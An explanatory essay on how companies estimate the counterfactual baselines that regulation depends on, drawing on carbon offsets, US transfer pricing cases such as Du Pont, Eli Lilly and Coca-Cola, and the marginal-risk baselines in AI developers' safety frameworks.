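# When developers estimate their own counterfactuals in safety and risk reporting

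## Why regulators ask companies for counterfactuals

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different. People can estimate counterfactuals but not observe them, yet much regulation relies on them. A multinational's tax bill depends on the prices that unrelated companies would have agreed on for the same transactions. A factory's income from carbon credits depends on what it would have emitted without them. The safeguards on a new AI model can depend on how dangerous the world would be without that model. In each case, the company with a stake in the estimate usually supplies it.

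The counterfactual level against which someone measures an effect, a price or a risk is a baseline. Once there is a baseline, the arithmetic is short:

effect = observed outcome − baseline

For a reduction the sign flips, so that a cut comes out as a positive number:

reduction = baseline − observed outcome

If a factory emitted 900 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year and would otherwise have emitted 1,000, it has cut 100 tonnes. Anyone with a meter can check the 900, but the 1,000 is a baseline, and the economist James Bushnell wrote in *The Economics of Carbon Offsets* (2010) that baselines "by definition cannot be observed". A small error in the baseline can also cause a much larger error in the estimated reduction. If the factory would really have emitted 950 tonnes, it cut only 50, so overstating the baseline by about 5 percent doubles the estimated reduction.

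A self-estimate is an estimate of a baseline made by the party whose obligations or rewards depend on it. Much regulation doesn't need one. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a company hands over an allowance for every tonne of its observed emissions, so the baseline, in Bushnell's account, is essentially zero. Carbon credits exist because many plants and forests lie outside any cap, and the remaining option is to pay their owners to emit less. That requires an estimate of what they would have emitted without the payment.

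### Three cases

When a foreign watchmaker sells watches to its own American subsidiary, a higher price moves more of the profit abroad. The two companies have the same owner, so the price isn't set by bargaining. Tax authorities therefore look for the arm's-length price, the price that unrelated parties would have agreed for the same transaction. Identical transactions "can rarely be located", according to the US regulation (*Allocation of income and deductions among taxpayers* in the eCFR), so the usual substitute is a comparable, a sufficiently similar transaction or firm outside the group.

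In one of the regulation's examples, a manufacturer charges outside buyers $100 a unit, with 2 percent off orders of 20 and 5 percent off orders of 100. Its parent company orders 60 at a time. With no other reliable information, a discount of 3.5 percent is a reasonable guess at what an outside buyer would get for the same order. If the parent orders 1,000 at a time, no outside buyer has ever placed an order that large, so the estimate has to come from economic or statistical analysis.

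Carbon credits are the second case. The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn credits that richer countries could count towards their emissions targets. Under the rules of the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, a project's credits equal its baseline emissions minus its actual emissions, adjusted for any emissions the project shifts elsewhere. The rules also require additionality, which means that the cut would not have happened without the credits.

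AI developers make a newer kind of counterfactual claim under their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, which implies a comparison with what they could do unaided. Some companies make the comparison explicit by stating how much marginal risk they will accept, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world without AI or one with rivals' models, while absolute risk is the total, whatever other models exist.

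Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two such baselines. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it offers as a reference point a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. For automated research, it compares the pace of AI progress with the pace expected without significant help from AI. Anthropic applies these tests in the risk reports it periodically publishes, which assess the risks from its models and the case for proceeding. In August 2026, according to Benzinga (2026), the company reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster. It did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but said it had become less confident of this. The pace without AI is an estimate, because no one has observed Anthropic's researchers working over the same period without their models.

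Governments wrote the tax and carbon rules, but AI developers mostly write their own frameworks, so the same company often chooses the threshold and estimates whether it has crossed it.

### Why the company makes the estimate

The simplest reason is that the company has the data. A plant's managers know the age of the boiler, the fuel contracts and what the board was planning to replace anyway. Economists who model the problem commonly assume that a regulator knows how baselines vary across an industry but not any one firm's baseline. Bushnell adds that the regulator may also be wrong about the average. The difference between what companies and regulators know is wider in AI. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers disclose only part of this. The leading companies also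 have internal systems more capable than anything an outsider can use.

Regulators also ask companies for counterfactuals because outside estimates are expensive. *An Evasive Topic*, the economist Agnar Sandmo's survey of the theory of tax evasion, quotes Adam Smith's 1776 complaint that collecting a tax might take "a great number of officers" whose salaries would use up most of the proceeds. Estimating a counterfactual from outside takes more work than checking a ledger, because the estimator has to reconstruct the company's choices as well as its accounts. For a frontier AI model, independent replication would mean repeating a development effort that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

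Under the UNFCCC rules, project participants had to set the baseline in a "transparent and conservative manner", and an accredited outside firm had to check it. The participants chose and hired that firm.

### Shading

A company that makes its own estimate can shade it, which means knowingly reporting a more favourable baseline than the one it believes. The standard account of when this kind of thing pays comes from Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, who treated undeclared income as a gamble. Sandmo's later survey puts the model compactly. A taxpayer owes tax at a rate *t*. Hiding a dollar saves *t* if nobody notices. With probability *p* the authority finds the dollar and charges a penalty rate *θ* on it, which is higher than *t* and takes the place of the ordinary tax. The expected gain on each hidden dollar is

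(1 − *p*)*t* − *p*(*θ* − *t*) = *t* − *pθ*

and hiding some income pays whenever

*t* > *pθ*

Cheating on taxes pays when the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. Caution limits how much a taxpayer hides but doesn't change this condition, because even a cautious taxpayer will take a small enough bet at favourable odds.

If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Realistic audit rates are well below one in ten, so the model seems to predict that nearly everyone cheats, and critics have objected to this. Sandmo replies that taxpayers may overestimate the chance of an audit, and that some would feel guilty or fear disgrace. The most relevant reply here is that employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax office. This gives the office a second record of the true figure, so an employee who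 understates their wages is virtually certain to be caught.

A baseline has no second record. Sandmo warns that his model treats discovery as equivalent to conviction, although a court may reject the authority's figure. For hidden wages that is a complication. For baselines it is most of the problem, and splitting *p* in two makes this visible:

*p* = *a* × *q*

Here *a* is the chance that somebody examines the estimate, and *q* is the chance that the examiner can then prove it wrong and enforce a penalty. If the penalty is twice the gain, examining every estimate (*a* = 1) still fails to deter shading when *q* is below one half. *q* is likely to be low wherever honest experts would disagree. Suppose their estimates of a plant's baseline range from 950 to 1,050 tonnes. A company that privately believes 980 and files 1,040 gains 60 tonnes' worth of credits, and no meter reading can prove that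 it lied. A heavier penalty could in principle make up for a low *q*, but at a *q* of 0.02 it would have to be fifty times the gain, even with every estimate examined, and some companies that had estimated honestly would have to pay it.

Shading is also hard to classify under the usual legal distinction between tax avoidance, where the taxpayer reports everything openly and relies on the rules, and evasion, where the taxpayer hides the transaction. A company that shades a baseline reports the number openly and hides only its own opinion of it.

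Companies can also raise the baseline by changing what they actually do. Bushnell describes firms that might invest in high-carbon equipment to earn credits for dropping it, or put off a clean-up they would otherwise have done. The filed baseline may then match the company's records even though the scheme is paying to remove emissions it caused.

### Selection

A credit scheme can go wrong even when every company is honest. Suppose 100 plants will each emit 1,000 tonnes next year, and none plans to change anything. Each estimates its own baseline in good faith, but the estimates are noisy, so 50 plants estimate 1,100 tonnes and 50 estimate 900. The average estimate is correct. A voluntary scheme then offers one credit for every tonne a plant emits below its baseline.

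The 50 plants with baselines of 1,100 join, because they will collect 100 credits each for carrying on as before. The other 50 would earn nothing, so they stay out. The scheme issues 5,000 credits, although no plant has cut its emissions. If all 100 had been required to join, and to pay for shortfalls as well as collect for surpluses, the errors would have cancelled out. Because plants can choose, only those with overestimated baselines take part. This causes over-crediting, which means issuing more credits than the tonnes of emissions avoided. If the buyers use those credits to emit more, total emissions rise by 5,000 tonnes.

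In practice, schemes do prompt some real cuts, so suppose next that every plant could cut 50 tonnes for $10 a tonne. The outcome depends on the credit price and how strict the scheme's baselines are.

| Scheme | Credits issued | Tonnes really cut |
|---|---|---|
| Credits sell for $20 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Credits sell for $8 | 5,000 | 0 |
| $20, every baseline lowered by 100 tonnes | 2,500 | 2,500 |
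| $20, every baseline lowered by 150 tonnes | 0 | 0 |

At $20 per credit, two thirds of the credits are spurious. The 50 plants with harsh baselines could have cut another 2,500 tonnes cheaply, but they didn't because they would have earned no credits for it. Paying less per credit makes matters worse, because plants stop cutting emissions but are still paid for the error in their baselines. Stricter baselines help until they drive out plants that would have made real cuts.

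Van Benthem and Kerr (2011), in *Bigger is Better*, reached similar conclusions with a formal model of payments for keeping forest. In the model, each landowner knows what clearing the land would earn, while the government estimates that figure with an error that is symmetric around zero. The government therefore pays some owners who would never have cleared, because it expects them to. It also offers nothing to some owners whom a payment would have persuaded, because it wrongly assumes they will keep their trees anyway, and these owners clear. Van Benthem and Kerr found that paying less than full value for credits cannot reduce the share of credits that are spurious, while stricter baselines generally can, though they make the program somewhat less efficient. Larger units also help, because errors average out within them. The government sets the baselines in this model, so selection remains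 a problem even when companies don't make the estimates.

Bushnell points out that how much harm selection does depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose forecasters had expected a dirtier industry and set the baselines for all 100 of the same plants at 1,100 tonnes. The scheme would issue 10,000 credits for no cuts, twice as many as with the mixed errors. But the plants emit 100,000 tonnes where the forecast was 110,000, so if the credit buyers emit 10,000 more, the total only reaches the forecast. With the mixed errors, the forecast was 100,000 tonnes and the total is 105,000. The credits raise emissions in both cases, but only with the mixed errors do emissions exceed what the planners had allowed for.

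### Four remedies

Regulators and companies keep returning to four remedies: documentation, audit, a fixed baseline and later correction.

Documentation means that the company records its data, method and assumptions when it makes the estimate. An examiner still cannot observe the true baseline, but can use these records to check whether the company ignored its own evidence. Under the UNFCCC rules, project participants could not keep the information behind a baseline confidential.

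In an audit, someone outside the company examines the estimate. The audit's value depends on what the auditor may see and who hires them. For AI, the nearest equivalent is external review, in which an outside organisation assesses a developer's risk report or its evidence. METR (2026), a research organisation, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. This conclusion leaves open whether the risk was in fact low, and an auditor of a counterfactual can likewise seldom do more than judge the argument for the estimate.

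A fixed baseline is set by a rule or an outside body instead of by the regulated party. This prevents the party from biasing the baseline in its own favor, but a fixed baseline fits individual cases less well. A 2023 baseline gives an AI developer a stable point of comparison, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, objects that threats change over time, in some cases for reasons unrelated to AI. Selection bias also remains in a voluntary emissions scheme, because the plants that already emit less than the fixed level have the most to gain from joining.

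Later correction means revising an estimate, and what the company owed or earned on it, once outcomes are known. The US rules on transfers of patents and other intangible property provide for this through what the eCFR calls "periodic adjustments". Correction works only to the extent that the outcome shows what the baseline would have been. A patent's profits are good evidence of what a stranger would have paid for it, but a plant's emissions after it joins a credit scheme are little evidence of what it would have emitted outside. Bushnell suggested filling that gap with randomised trials, in which a scheme would accept some applicants and keep others as a control group. He wrote that, as of 2010, nobody had tried this in a carbon offset market.

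## Arm's-length pricing before 1986

A transfer price is the price one company in a group charges another. It does not change the group's profit before tax, but it determines how much of that profit each country can tax.

Suppose an American manufacturer makes a pump for $60 and sells it to its subsidiary in a low-tax country. The subsidiary spends $10 on selling the pump and gets $100 for it from a customer. The group earns $30 before tax, whatever the internal price is. The American tax rate is 48 percent, as it was for much of the 1970s, and the foreign rate is 10 percent.

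| Internal price | US profit | US tax | Foreign profit | Foreign tax | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $85 | $25 | $12.00 | $5 | $0.50 | $12.50 |
| $65 | $5 | $2.40 | $25 | $2.50 | $4.90 |

Cutting the internal price by $20 saves $7.60 a pump:

tax saved = profit moved × difference in tax rates = $20 × (0.48 − 0.10) = $7.60

The factory does the same work and the customer pays the same price. To object, the American tax authority has to argue that unrelated companies would have agreed on a price closer to $85.

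### Where the standard came from

Congress gave the tax authorities some power over related companies in 1917 and strengthened their power to move income from one company to another in 1928, according to the Treasury Department's *A Study of Intercompany Pricing* (1988). Neither law included a test for how much income to move.

Meanwhile, the League of Nations was working on the related problem of two countries taxing the same profit. Mitchell Carroll, an American tax lawyer, surveyed national practices for the League. His 1933 report favoured taxing each part of an international business as if it were a separate enterprise with its own accounts, rather than dividing the total profit by a formula. A League draft treaty applied this idea to subsidiaries the same year. US regulations adopted it in 1935, and the standard they set for every case was "that of an uncontrolled taxpayer dealing at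 arm's length with another uncontrolled taxpayer".

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, later put the arm's-length principle into Article 9 of its model tax treaty, first drafted in 1963. Article 9 lets a country tax the profits that a company would have earned "but for" the special conditions between it and a related company. Many countries copied the model into their own treaties, so a counterfactual became the usual basis for dividing a multinational group's profit between countries.

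The 1935 regulations didn't say how to find the arm's-length price, and American courts looked for full value, a fair price, or a fair price with a reasonable profit. This mattered less while few American companies had foreign subsidiaries. By 1962 many did, and the House of Representatives voted to divide their profits by formula unless a company could point to a comparable transaction between unrelated companies. The Senate dropped the formula, and Congress asked the Treasury to write better guidelines instead.

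### The three methods of 1968

The Treasury's answer, issued in 1968, described three methods for sales of goods and ranked them.

The comparable uncontrolled price method came first. It uses the price of an actual sale between unrelated parties. If the pump manufacturer also sells the same pump to an independent distributor for $84 on similar terms, the arm's-length price is about $84. The company needs such a sale of an identical or nearly identical product, and enough detail about the sale to price any small differences. Its own sales to outsiders are the easiest source, since other companies usually keep their prices secret.

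The resale price method starts with the price the final customer pays and subtracts the gross margin that independent distributors keep on similar resales. If the customer pays $100 and those distributors keep 15 percent, the internal price should be $85. The company knows its own resale price, but it also needs the margins of independent distributors who do similar work in a similar market. The products need not match closely. In one example from the regulations, a company buys toasters from outsiders and electric mixers from a related company, and resells both. Its 20 percent margin on toasters is a fair starting point for the mixers, but the company must adjust it because only the mixers carry a 90-day warranty. The method best suits a distributor that doesn't add much value to the product by processing it or attaching a valuable trademark.

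The cost plus method starts with the $60 production cost and adds the gross markup that independent manufacturers earn on similar work. At a markup of 25 percent, the price is $75. The company needs reliable cost accounts and evidence of other manufacturers' markups. The regulations suggested this method for cases where the buyer then processes the goods or adds value with its own trademark or patent.

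If none of the three methods fitted, the company or the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could choose "some appropriate method" of its own, which became known as the fourth method.

The resale price and cost plus methods give prices for the pump that differ by $10. Resale price gives the distributor an ordinary margin and leaves the rest of the profit with the manufacturer, while cost plus gives the manufacturer an ordinary markup and leaves the rest with the distributor. In a competitive trade, little profit remains beyond these ordinary returns, so the two prices should be close. If the pump is unusually profitable, the choice of method determines who gets the extra profit, and data from companies that earn ordinary returns don't show how two unrelated companies would have split it.

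Some companies had asked the Treasury for safe harbours, fixed profit margins within which the IRS would leave them alone. The Treasury refused for sales of goods because returns varied too much, even within one industry, and because a safe harbour would have applied only to companies that couldn't document a more favourable margin. Voluntary carbon schemes have the same selection problem. The regulations did include safe harbours for some loans, services and rentals, but there too a company could reject the fixed figure if it could prove a better one.

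### Du Pont's Swiss subsidiary

Du Pont, the American chemical company, created a Swiss sales subsidiary called DISA in 1959. Du Pont sold its products to DISA, which resold them abroad, mostly through independent distributors. DISA did real marketing work, but the United States Court of Claims found in *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. United States* (1979) that Du Pont had chosen the prices it charged DISA for tax reasons.

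An internal memo had recommended charging the subsidiary less than an arm's-length price. The tax agent might not challenge the price, and if he did, Du Pont might win. If it lost, it would negotiate a price no higher than the arm's-length one, so by this reasoning Du Pont would be "no worse off". In Allingham and Sandmo's model, this reasoning amounts to assuming that the penalty rate *θ* equals the tax rate *t*, in which case underpricing is profitable whenever the chance of being caught and corrected is below 100 percent. The assumption remained reasonable for a long time. As late as 1988, the Treasury Department reported that the IRS had only infrequently imposed penalties in transfer pricing cases.

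Du Pont's finance and legal staff set the prices without consulting the departments that made the goods. They aimed to leave DISA with 75 percent of the combined profit, but mistakes in the scheme kept its share to 48 percent in 1959 and 57 percent in 1960. The official responsible conceded that he would have moved 99 percent if he had thought the IRS would accept it.

The IRS moved about $18 million of income back to the parent. Du Pont paid the extra tax and sued for a refund, relying on the resale price method and offering 21 independent distributors as comparables. The six it thought closest had gross margins of 19.5 to 38 percent of sales, and DISA's 26 percent was within that range. But those six spent 11.5 to 27.5 percent of sales on running their businesses, while DISA spent about 7 percent, so DISA was earning a normal distributor's margin for much less work. The six also dealt mainly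 in electronics and cameras, and mostly in the United States. Both sides agreed that nobody knew of an independent company like DISA.

That ruled out Du Pont's number but didn't provide a replacement. By the time of the trial, the government still defended the IRS's $18 million figure but no longer defended how the IRS had calculated it. The Court of Claims accepted the figure as within a "zone of reasonableness", largely because of DISA's profits. DISA's return on capital had been 450 percent in 1959 and 147 percent in 1960, against an average of 9.5 percent for 1,133 other companies. Even after the IRS's adjustment, DISA did better than 96 percent of them. This is good evidence that Du Pont's prices were too low, but a wide range of higher prices would have looked reasonable.

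The bad motives shown in the memos would not have lost Du Pont the case on their own. The judges wrote that the plan was neither illegal nor immoral, and that Du Pont could probably have won by sheer luck if a proper comparable had turned up.

U.S. Steel won the following year with a weak comparable. Its shipping subsidiary carried ore from Venezuela and charged the parent the same rate as it charged other steel companies. According to the Treasury Department, those companies were few, shipped much less and had no long-term relationship with the subsidiary. The government also had evidence that other shippers would have charged far less for U.S. Steel's ten million tons a year. An appeals court still accepted the rate, so a weak comparable could outweigh strong evidence of what a company would have paid.

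### Eli Lilly's painkiller

Unlike Du Pont, whose problem was an unusual subsidiary, the drug company Eli Lilly had an unusual product, Darvon. This patented painkiller was the most heavily prescribed drug in the United States from 1960 to 1973. In 1966 Lilly transferred the patents and manufacturing know-how to a subsidiary in Puerto Rico, which offered tax incentives, and received shares in return. The subsidiary made the drug and sold it to Lilly. Because the low-tax company was now the seller, a higher internal price saved tax.

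The IRS argued that unrelated companies would never have transferred such patents in exchange for shares, and that the subsidiary should earn only a contract manufacturer's profit. In *Eli Lilly and Co. v. Commissioner* (1985), the Tax Court let the subsidiary keep income from the patents but revised the prices. The Seventh Circuit upheld most of that decision on appeal in *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Commissioner* (1988).

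For 1971 and 1972 there was no outside price to use, because the subsidiary was the only manufacturer of the drug in the United States or Puerto Rico. Lilly compared its profit from marketing Darvon with its profit from making and marketing its nine next best-selling products. The courts rejected the comparison, partly because the Darvon brand may have been worth more than the others. The Tax Court then split the profit in steps:

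1. The subsidiary kept the money saved by manufacturing in Puerto Rico.
2. It also received a profit equal to 100 percent of its manufacturing costs.
3. Lilly received a profit equal to 100 percent of its marketing costs. Its own formula had given it 25 percent.
4. The court divided what remained, which it attributed to the patents, the know-how and the brand, by giving 45 percent to Lilly and 55 percent to the subsidiary. Lilly's formula had divided it 40 to 60.

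The last step covered about $25.5 million in 1971, so changing the split by five percentage points shifted about $1.3 million of income. According to the Treasury Department, the Tax Court gave little reason for choosing 45–55 beyond its best judgment and Lilly's failure to prove a better figure. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that such judgments "must rely largely on intuitions", though informed ones.

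A comparable did appear for 1973, but only because the patent on Darvon's main ingredient had expired and other manufacturers had entered the market. One of them sold a similar drug to an unrelated company for $7.55 per 500-capsule bottle, while Lilly's subsidiary charged $12.17. Lilly explained the difference with its stricter quality control, more generous credit and a second patent, among other things. The Tax Court accepted about half of the difference and arrived at $9.80, and the appeals court disagreed only with a component worth less than 48 cents. Even with a real outside sale as the starting point, adjustments added about 30 percent to the price.

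### What the auditors found in 1981

Court cases are the hard ones, so comparables may be missing more often in them than in ordinary IRS examinations. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed ordinary examinations of 519 multinationals in *IRS Could Better Protect U.S. Tax Interests* (1981). It found 403 adjustments to dealings with foreign subsidiaries, worth $277.5 million in income. Only 12 of the adjustments, or 3 percent, were based on comparable uncontrolled transactions.

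That figure is a share of all 403 cases, including 240 in which the IRS applied a safe harbour for loans, services or rentals and didn't need a comparable. Without those cases and the ones where GAO couldn't identify a method or none applied, the share was 12 of 119, or about 10 percent. For sales of goods it was 5 of 34, but those five accounted for only 2 percent of the money. The fourth method, on which the regulations gave the least guidance, accounted for 86 percent.

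GAO's sample also contains only cases in which the IRS changed the company's figures. A company with a good comparable may never have needed an adjustment. Other surveys from 1972 to 1987, collected by the Treasury Department, put the use of comparable prices at 20 to 41 percent. The Treasury thought examiners could find comparables in a significant number of cases, though often only with ingenuity and persistence.

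Examiners who couldn't find a comparable arm's-length transaction had to improvise. In one case GAO described, a parent sold chemicals to a distributor in a tax haven. Independent American distributors of the parent's chemicals earned a gross margin of 27.7 percent. After long discussions with the company, the examiner added 4.1 points for differences in selling, 0.5 for warehousing and 4 for markets, for a total of 36.3 percent. He wrote in his report that the adjustment could not be tied to a realistic, factual situation. In another case, an examiner cut a drug royalty from 9 percent to 5 percent, partly on the ground that companies had long considered 5 percent a good return on a financial investment.

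This work was slow and could bring in little extra tax. Some examiners told GAO that colleagues preferred other international issues and pursued only flagrant pricing abuses. Together, the adjustments raised the American parents' reported profits by 0.9 percent. Neither GAO nor the IRS knew how much income had been shifted, so nobody could tell whether the adjustments covered most of it or a small part.

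### The case for keeping it

The main argument for the arm's-length standard is equal treatment. If two distributors do the same work and bear the same risks, their taxable profits should not differ just because a multinational owns one of them. The standard also uses market evidence where it exists, and it works reasonably well for ordinary goods with outside buyers.

Critics of arm's-length pricing replied that companies in a corporate group do not deal with each other as unrelated companies would. Many of the components they trade are never sold outside the group, and companies often integrate because doing so is cheaper than dealing at arm's length. American states had long divided the income of such groups by formula, commonly using the shares of property, payroll and sales in each place. Such a formula needs no hypothetical price, but it does require agreement on which companies belong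 to the group and how to compare their payrolls and property across countries.

The other argument for the standard is that countries share it. Suppose the American authorities raise the price of the pump from $65 to $85 and the foreign country keeps using $65. Each country now taxes a profit of $25, although the group earned only $30 in total, and the total tax is $14.50 instead of the $12.50 due if both used $85. Since 1977, Article 9 of the OECD model has required the second country to make a matching adjustment, but only if it agrees with the first country's figure. A shared standard gives the two governments a basis for negotiating, but it can't guarantee that they will agree on the price.

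If only one country switched to a formula, the mismatch could be worse. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (1983) noted that the Treasury had objected to the states' formulas because they departed from the international norm of accounting for companies in each country separately. GAO recognised the danger of double taxation but still recommended that the Treasury study other ways of dividing income, including formulas. The Treasury declined. When Congress changed the law in 1986, it kept the arm's-length standard and tied payments for patents and similar property to the income the property produced.

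## Transfer pricing since 1986

The 1986 law added a sentence to section 482 of the tax code, which governs dealings between related companies. It requires their payments for intangible property to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". Until then, a company with an exceptional drug could defend a low royalty by pointing to what unrelated companies paid for ordinary patents. The new sentence made the drug's actual profits relevant, so the IRS could later correct a company's forecast.

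### Later correction

Suppose an American drug company licenses a patent to its Irish subsidiary. It forecasts that the subsidiary will earn $100 million a year from the drug before paying for the patent, and sets the royalty at $40 million a year. The subsidiary actually earns $300 million a year. Under Treasury regulations completed in 1994, the IRS can raise the royalty to reflect the higher profits. It generally leaves the royalty alone if total profits to date are between 80 and 120 percent of the forecast, or if an extraordinary event that nobody could have anticipated caused the difference. If profits stay within that range for five years, the IRS can't adjust the royalty in later years.

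An honest forecast can also turn out wrong. Suppose an experimental drug has a one in ten chance of earning $1 billion and will otherwise earn nothing. Ignoring interest and caution about risk, a stranger would pay $100 million for it, so the company charges its subsidiary $100 million. If the drug succeeds, the IRS raises the price to the full $1 billion. If it fails, nobody refunds the $100 million. The average price is then

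0.1 × $1,000 million + 0.9 × $100 million = $190 million

which is nearly twice the arm's-length price. A real adjustment would leave the subsidiary some of the profit, but any correction that only goes upwards has this bias. Without a correction, though, the company could claim that the chance of success was one in fifty and charge $20 million. If the drug then succeeded, the company could call it luck, and a single success can't prove otherwise.

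The OECD's guidance, issued in 2015 and expanded in 2018, uses outcomes more cautiously. It covers "hard-to-value intangibles", which have no reliable comparables and very uncertain forecasts at the time of the transfer. Tax authorities may treat the actual profits as presumptive evidence about whether the forecast was reasonable. The company can rebut this by producing its original forecast and showing either that it couldn't have foreseen what happened or that it gave the outcome a fair probability. The authority also leaves the price alone if the correction would change it by no more than 20 percent. If a drug succeeds against one-in-ten odds, the company should owe nothing extra under the OECD approach, provided its records show that one in ten was a sensible estimate, whereas under the American rule it may owe more just because the drug did well.

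Companies responded partly by changing what they transferred. Under a cost-sharing arrangement, a foreign subsidiary pays part of the cost of developing future technology and owns the resulting rights in its region. The group needs to set a price, known as the buy-in, only for technology that already exists, and it can set up the arrangement while that technology is still worth little. The IRS tried to multiply the buy-ins reported by Amazon and by Veritas, a software company, but courts rejected most or all of the increase in both cases.

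Regulations from 2009 gave the IRS a new way to value buy-ins and a new test for when it can revise them. It can revise a buy-in if the present value of the subsidiary's profits turns out to be more than one and a half times the present value of its investment, or less than two thirds of it.

### Profit-based methods

The 1994 regulations also dropped the ranking of the 1968 methods and told companies to use whichever method gave the most reliable result. One new option, the comparable profits method, needs no comparable price at all. It relies on the idea that independent companies doing similar work should earn similar returns, and it has four steps:

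1. Choose which of the two related companies to test. This is normally the simpler one, without valuable patents or brands of its own.
2. Choose a measure of profit, such as operating profit as a share of sales.
3. Find independent companies that do similar work, and calculate the same measure for each.
4. Set aside roughly the top and bottom quarters of the results. If the tested company's profit is in the middle range, the IRS normally leaves it alone. Otherwise the IRS normally moves it to the median.

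The method became popular because company accounts are much easier to find than prices between unrelated companies. But somebody still has to choose the comparables. The pump distributor resells each pump for $100 and spends $10 on selling it. Suppose a search finds eight independent distributors with operating margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 percent.

| Comparables used | Middle range | Median | Internal price at the median |
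|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2.5% to 6.5% | 4.5% | $85.50 |
| Without the two least profitable | 4% to 7% | 5.5% | $84.50 |
| Without the two most profitable | 2% to 5% | 3.5% | $86.50 |

The group wants the distributor, which is in a low-tax country, to earn as much as possible. It might argue that the two least profitable comparables are start-ups and drop them. It can then report a 7 percent margin, which implies an internal price of $83, and say that the margin is within the range. The IRS might argue that the two most profitable comparables own valuable brands and drop those. That makes the 7 percent margin too high, so the IRS cuts it to 3.5 percent. The two sides differ by $3.50 a pump, more than a tenth of the group's $30 profit, although both used the same method and had respectable reasons for their exclusions.

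The method also assigns all the unusual profit to the untested company. This is reasonable if the tested company does routine work, which companies often dispute. Amgen, a biotechnology company, is contesting the IRS's use of the method on its Puerto Rican manufacturing subsidiary, which Amgen says has real expertise and bears real risk. The unresolved question is how closely comparables must match. In Covington's *Top International Tax Cases to Watch in 2nd Half of 2026* (2026), the tax lawyer Lauren Ross predicted that a strict standard would force companies to re-examine the comparables they already use. A loose standard would give companies more flexibility but also give the IRS very broad power to propose adjustments.

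### Documentation

Congress strengthened the penalties for poorly supported transfer prices in the early 1990s. Under section 6662(e) of the tax code, a company pays a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax if the IRS's net adjustment exceeds $5 million or 10 percent of its gross receipts, whichever is less. The penalty rises to 40 percent for adjustments above $20 million or 20 percent of receipts. To avoid it, the company must show that it chose and applied its pricing method reasonably, have the supporting records when it files its return, and provide them within 30 days of an IRS request.

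American tax law usually excuses a penalty if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Section 6662(e) removes this defence for transfer pricing adjustments unless the company meets the documentation rules. A company that priced its goods honestly but kept no records can therefore owe the penalty if the IRS later wins a large adjustment. California's law on frontier AI, by contrast, excuses some misleading statements about risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

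In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a 20 percent penalty on top of the tax makes *θ* equal to 1.2*t*. Leaving interest aside, shading pays whenever the chance of being caught and corrected is below 1/1.2, or 83 percent. A 40 percent penalty lowers that threshold only to 71 percent. A company with adequate records owes no penalty, so it is in the position Du Pont's memo described.

The rule therefore does little to deter a company from slanting an estimate in its own favor if the estimate is well documented. Its main benefit is that the company has to commit to a method and name its comparables before knowing whether anyone will examine them. This gives an examiner a better chance of finding a mistake.

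Companies responded by commissioning annual transfer pricing studies, usually from accounting firms. The records don't have to exist until the company files its return, months after the year ends, so it can choose a price for tax reasons and then look for comparables that support it. Since 2016, many countries have also required groups with revenue of at least €750 million to report their profits, taxes, staff and tangible assets in each country. A tax authority can use the report to spot a subsidiary with five employees and a billion dollars of profit, but it still needs a separate pricing analysis to justify an adjustment.

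### Advance pricing agreements

In an advance pricing agreement, a company and a tax authority agree on a transfer pricing method before the company files its returns. The IRS started offering these agreements in 1991. The company proposes a method and discloses its business plans, and the two sides negotiate an acceptable range of profits and the assumptions on which the agreement depends. An agreement typically lasts about five years, and the company reports each year on whether it has complied. If the other country's tax authority also signs, the agreement protects the company from being taxed twice on the same profit. The IRS completed 156 agreements in 2023, up from 77 in 2022.

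These agreements guarantee that somebody examines the estimate before either side knows how the profits will turn out. But they are voluntary, and a company that expects the IRS to accept its existing prices, or never to look at them, has little reason to apply. Outsiders can't check the agreements because Congress made them confidential in 1999.

A government may also be generous to a company it wants to attract. In 2016 the European Commission decided that two Irish tax rulings, from 1991 and 2007, had illegally allowed Apple to attribute most of the profits of two subsidiaries to head offices that existed only on paper. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the Commission's order that Ireland recover about €13 billion. The rulings were less formal than a modern agreement, but they illustrate why it is useful to have a second country sign.

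### Coca-Cola

Coca-Cola's foreign affiliates make the concentrate for its drinks and sell it to bottlers. They must pay the American parent for the use of its trademarks and recipes. In 1996 the company and the IRS settled the tax years 1987 to 1995 with a formula known as 10-50-50. According to Bloomberg Government's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?*, the affiliates kept profit equal to 10 percent of their sales and split any remaining profit equally with the parent. If an affiliate sold $100 of concentrate that cost it $20, it would keep $10 of the $80 profit plus half of the other $70, for a total of $45, and the parent would get $35.

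Coca-Cola kept using the formula, and the IRS accepted it in five rounds of audits covering 1996 to 2006. For 2007 to 2009, the IRS switched to the comparable profits method and compared the affiliates with independent Coca-Cola bottlers, which earned much less. Coca-Cola (2026) told its investors that the change moved more than $9 billion of income to the parent and added about $3.3 billion of tax. Coca-Cola maintained that it owed no extra tax.

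The Tax Court mostly agreed with the IRS in 2020, but it let Coca-Cola count dividends the affiliates had already paid against the larger royalties they now owed. In August 2024, the court set the final figure at $2.7 billion in additional tax, or $6.0 billion with interest.

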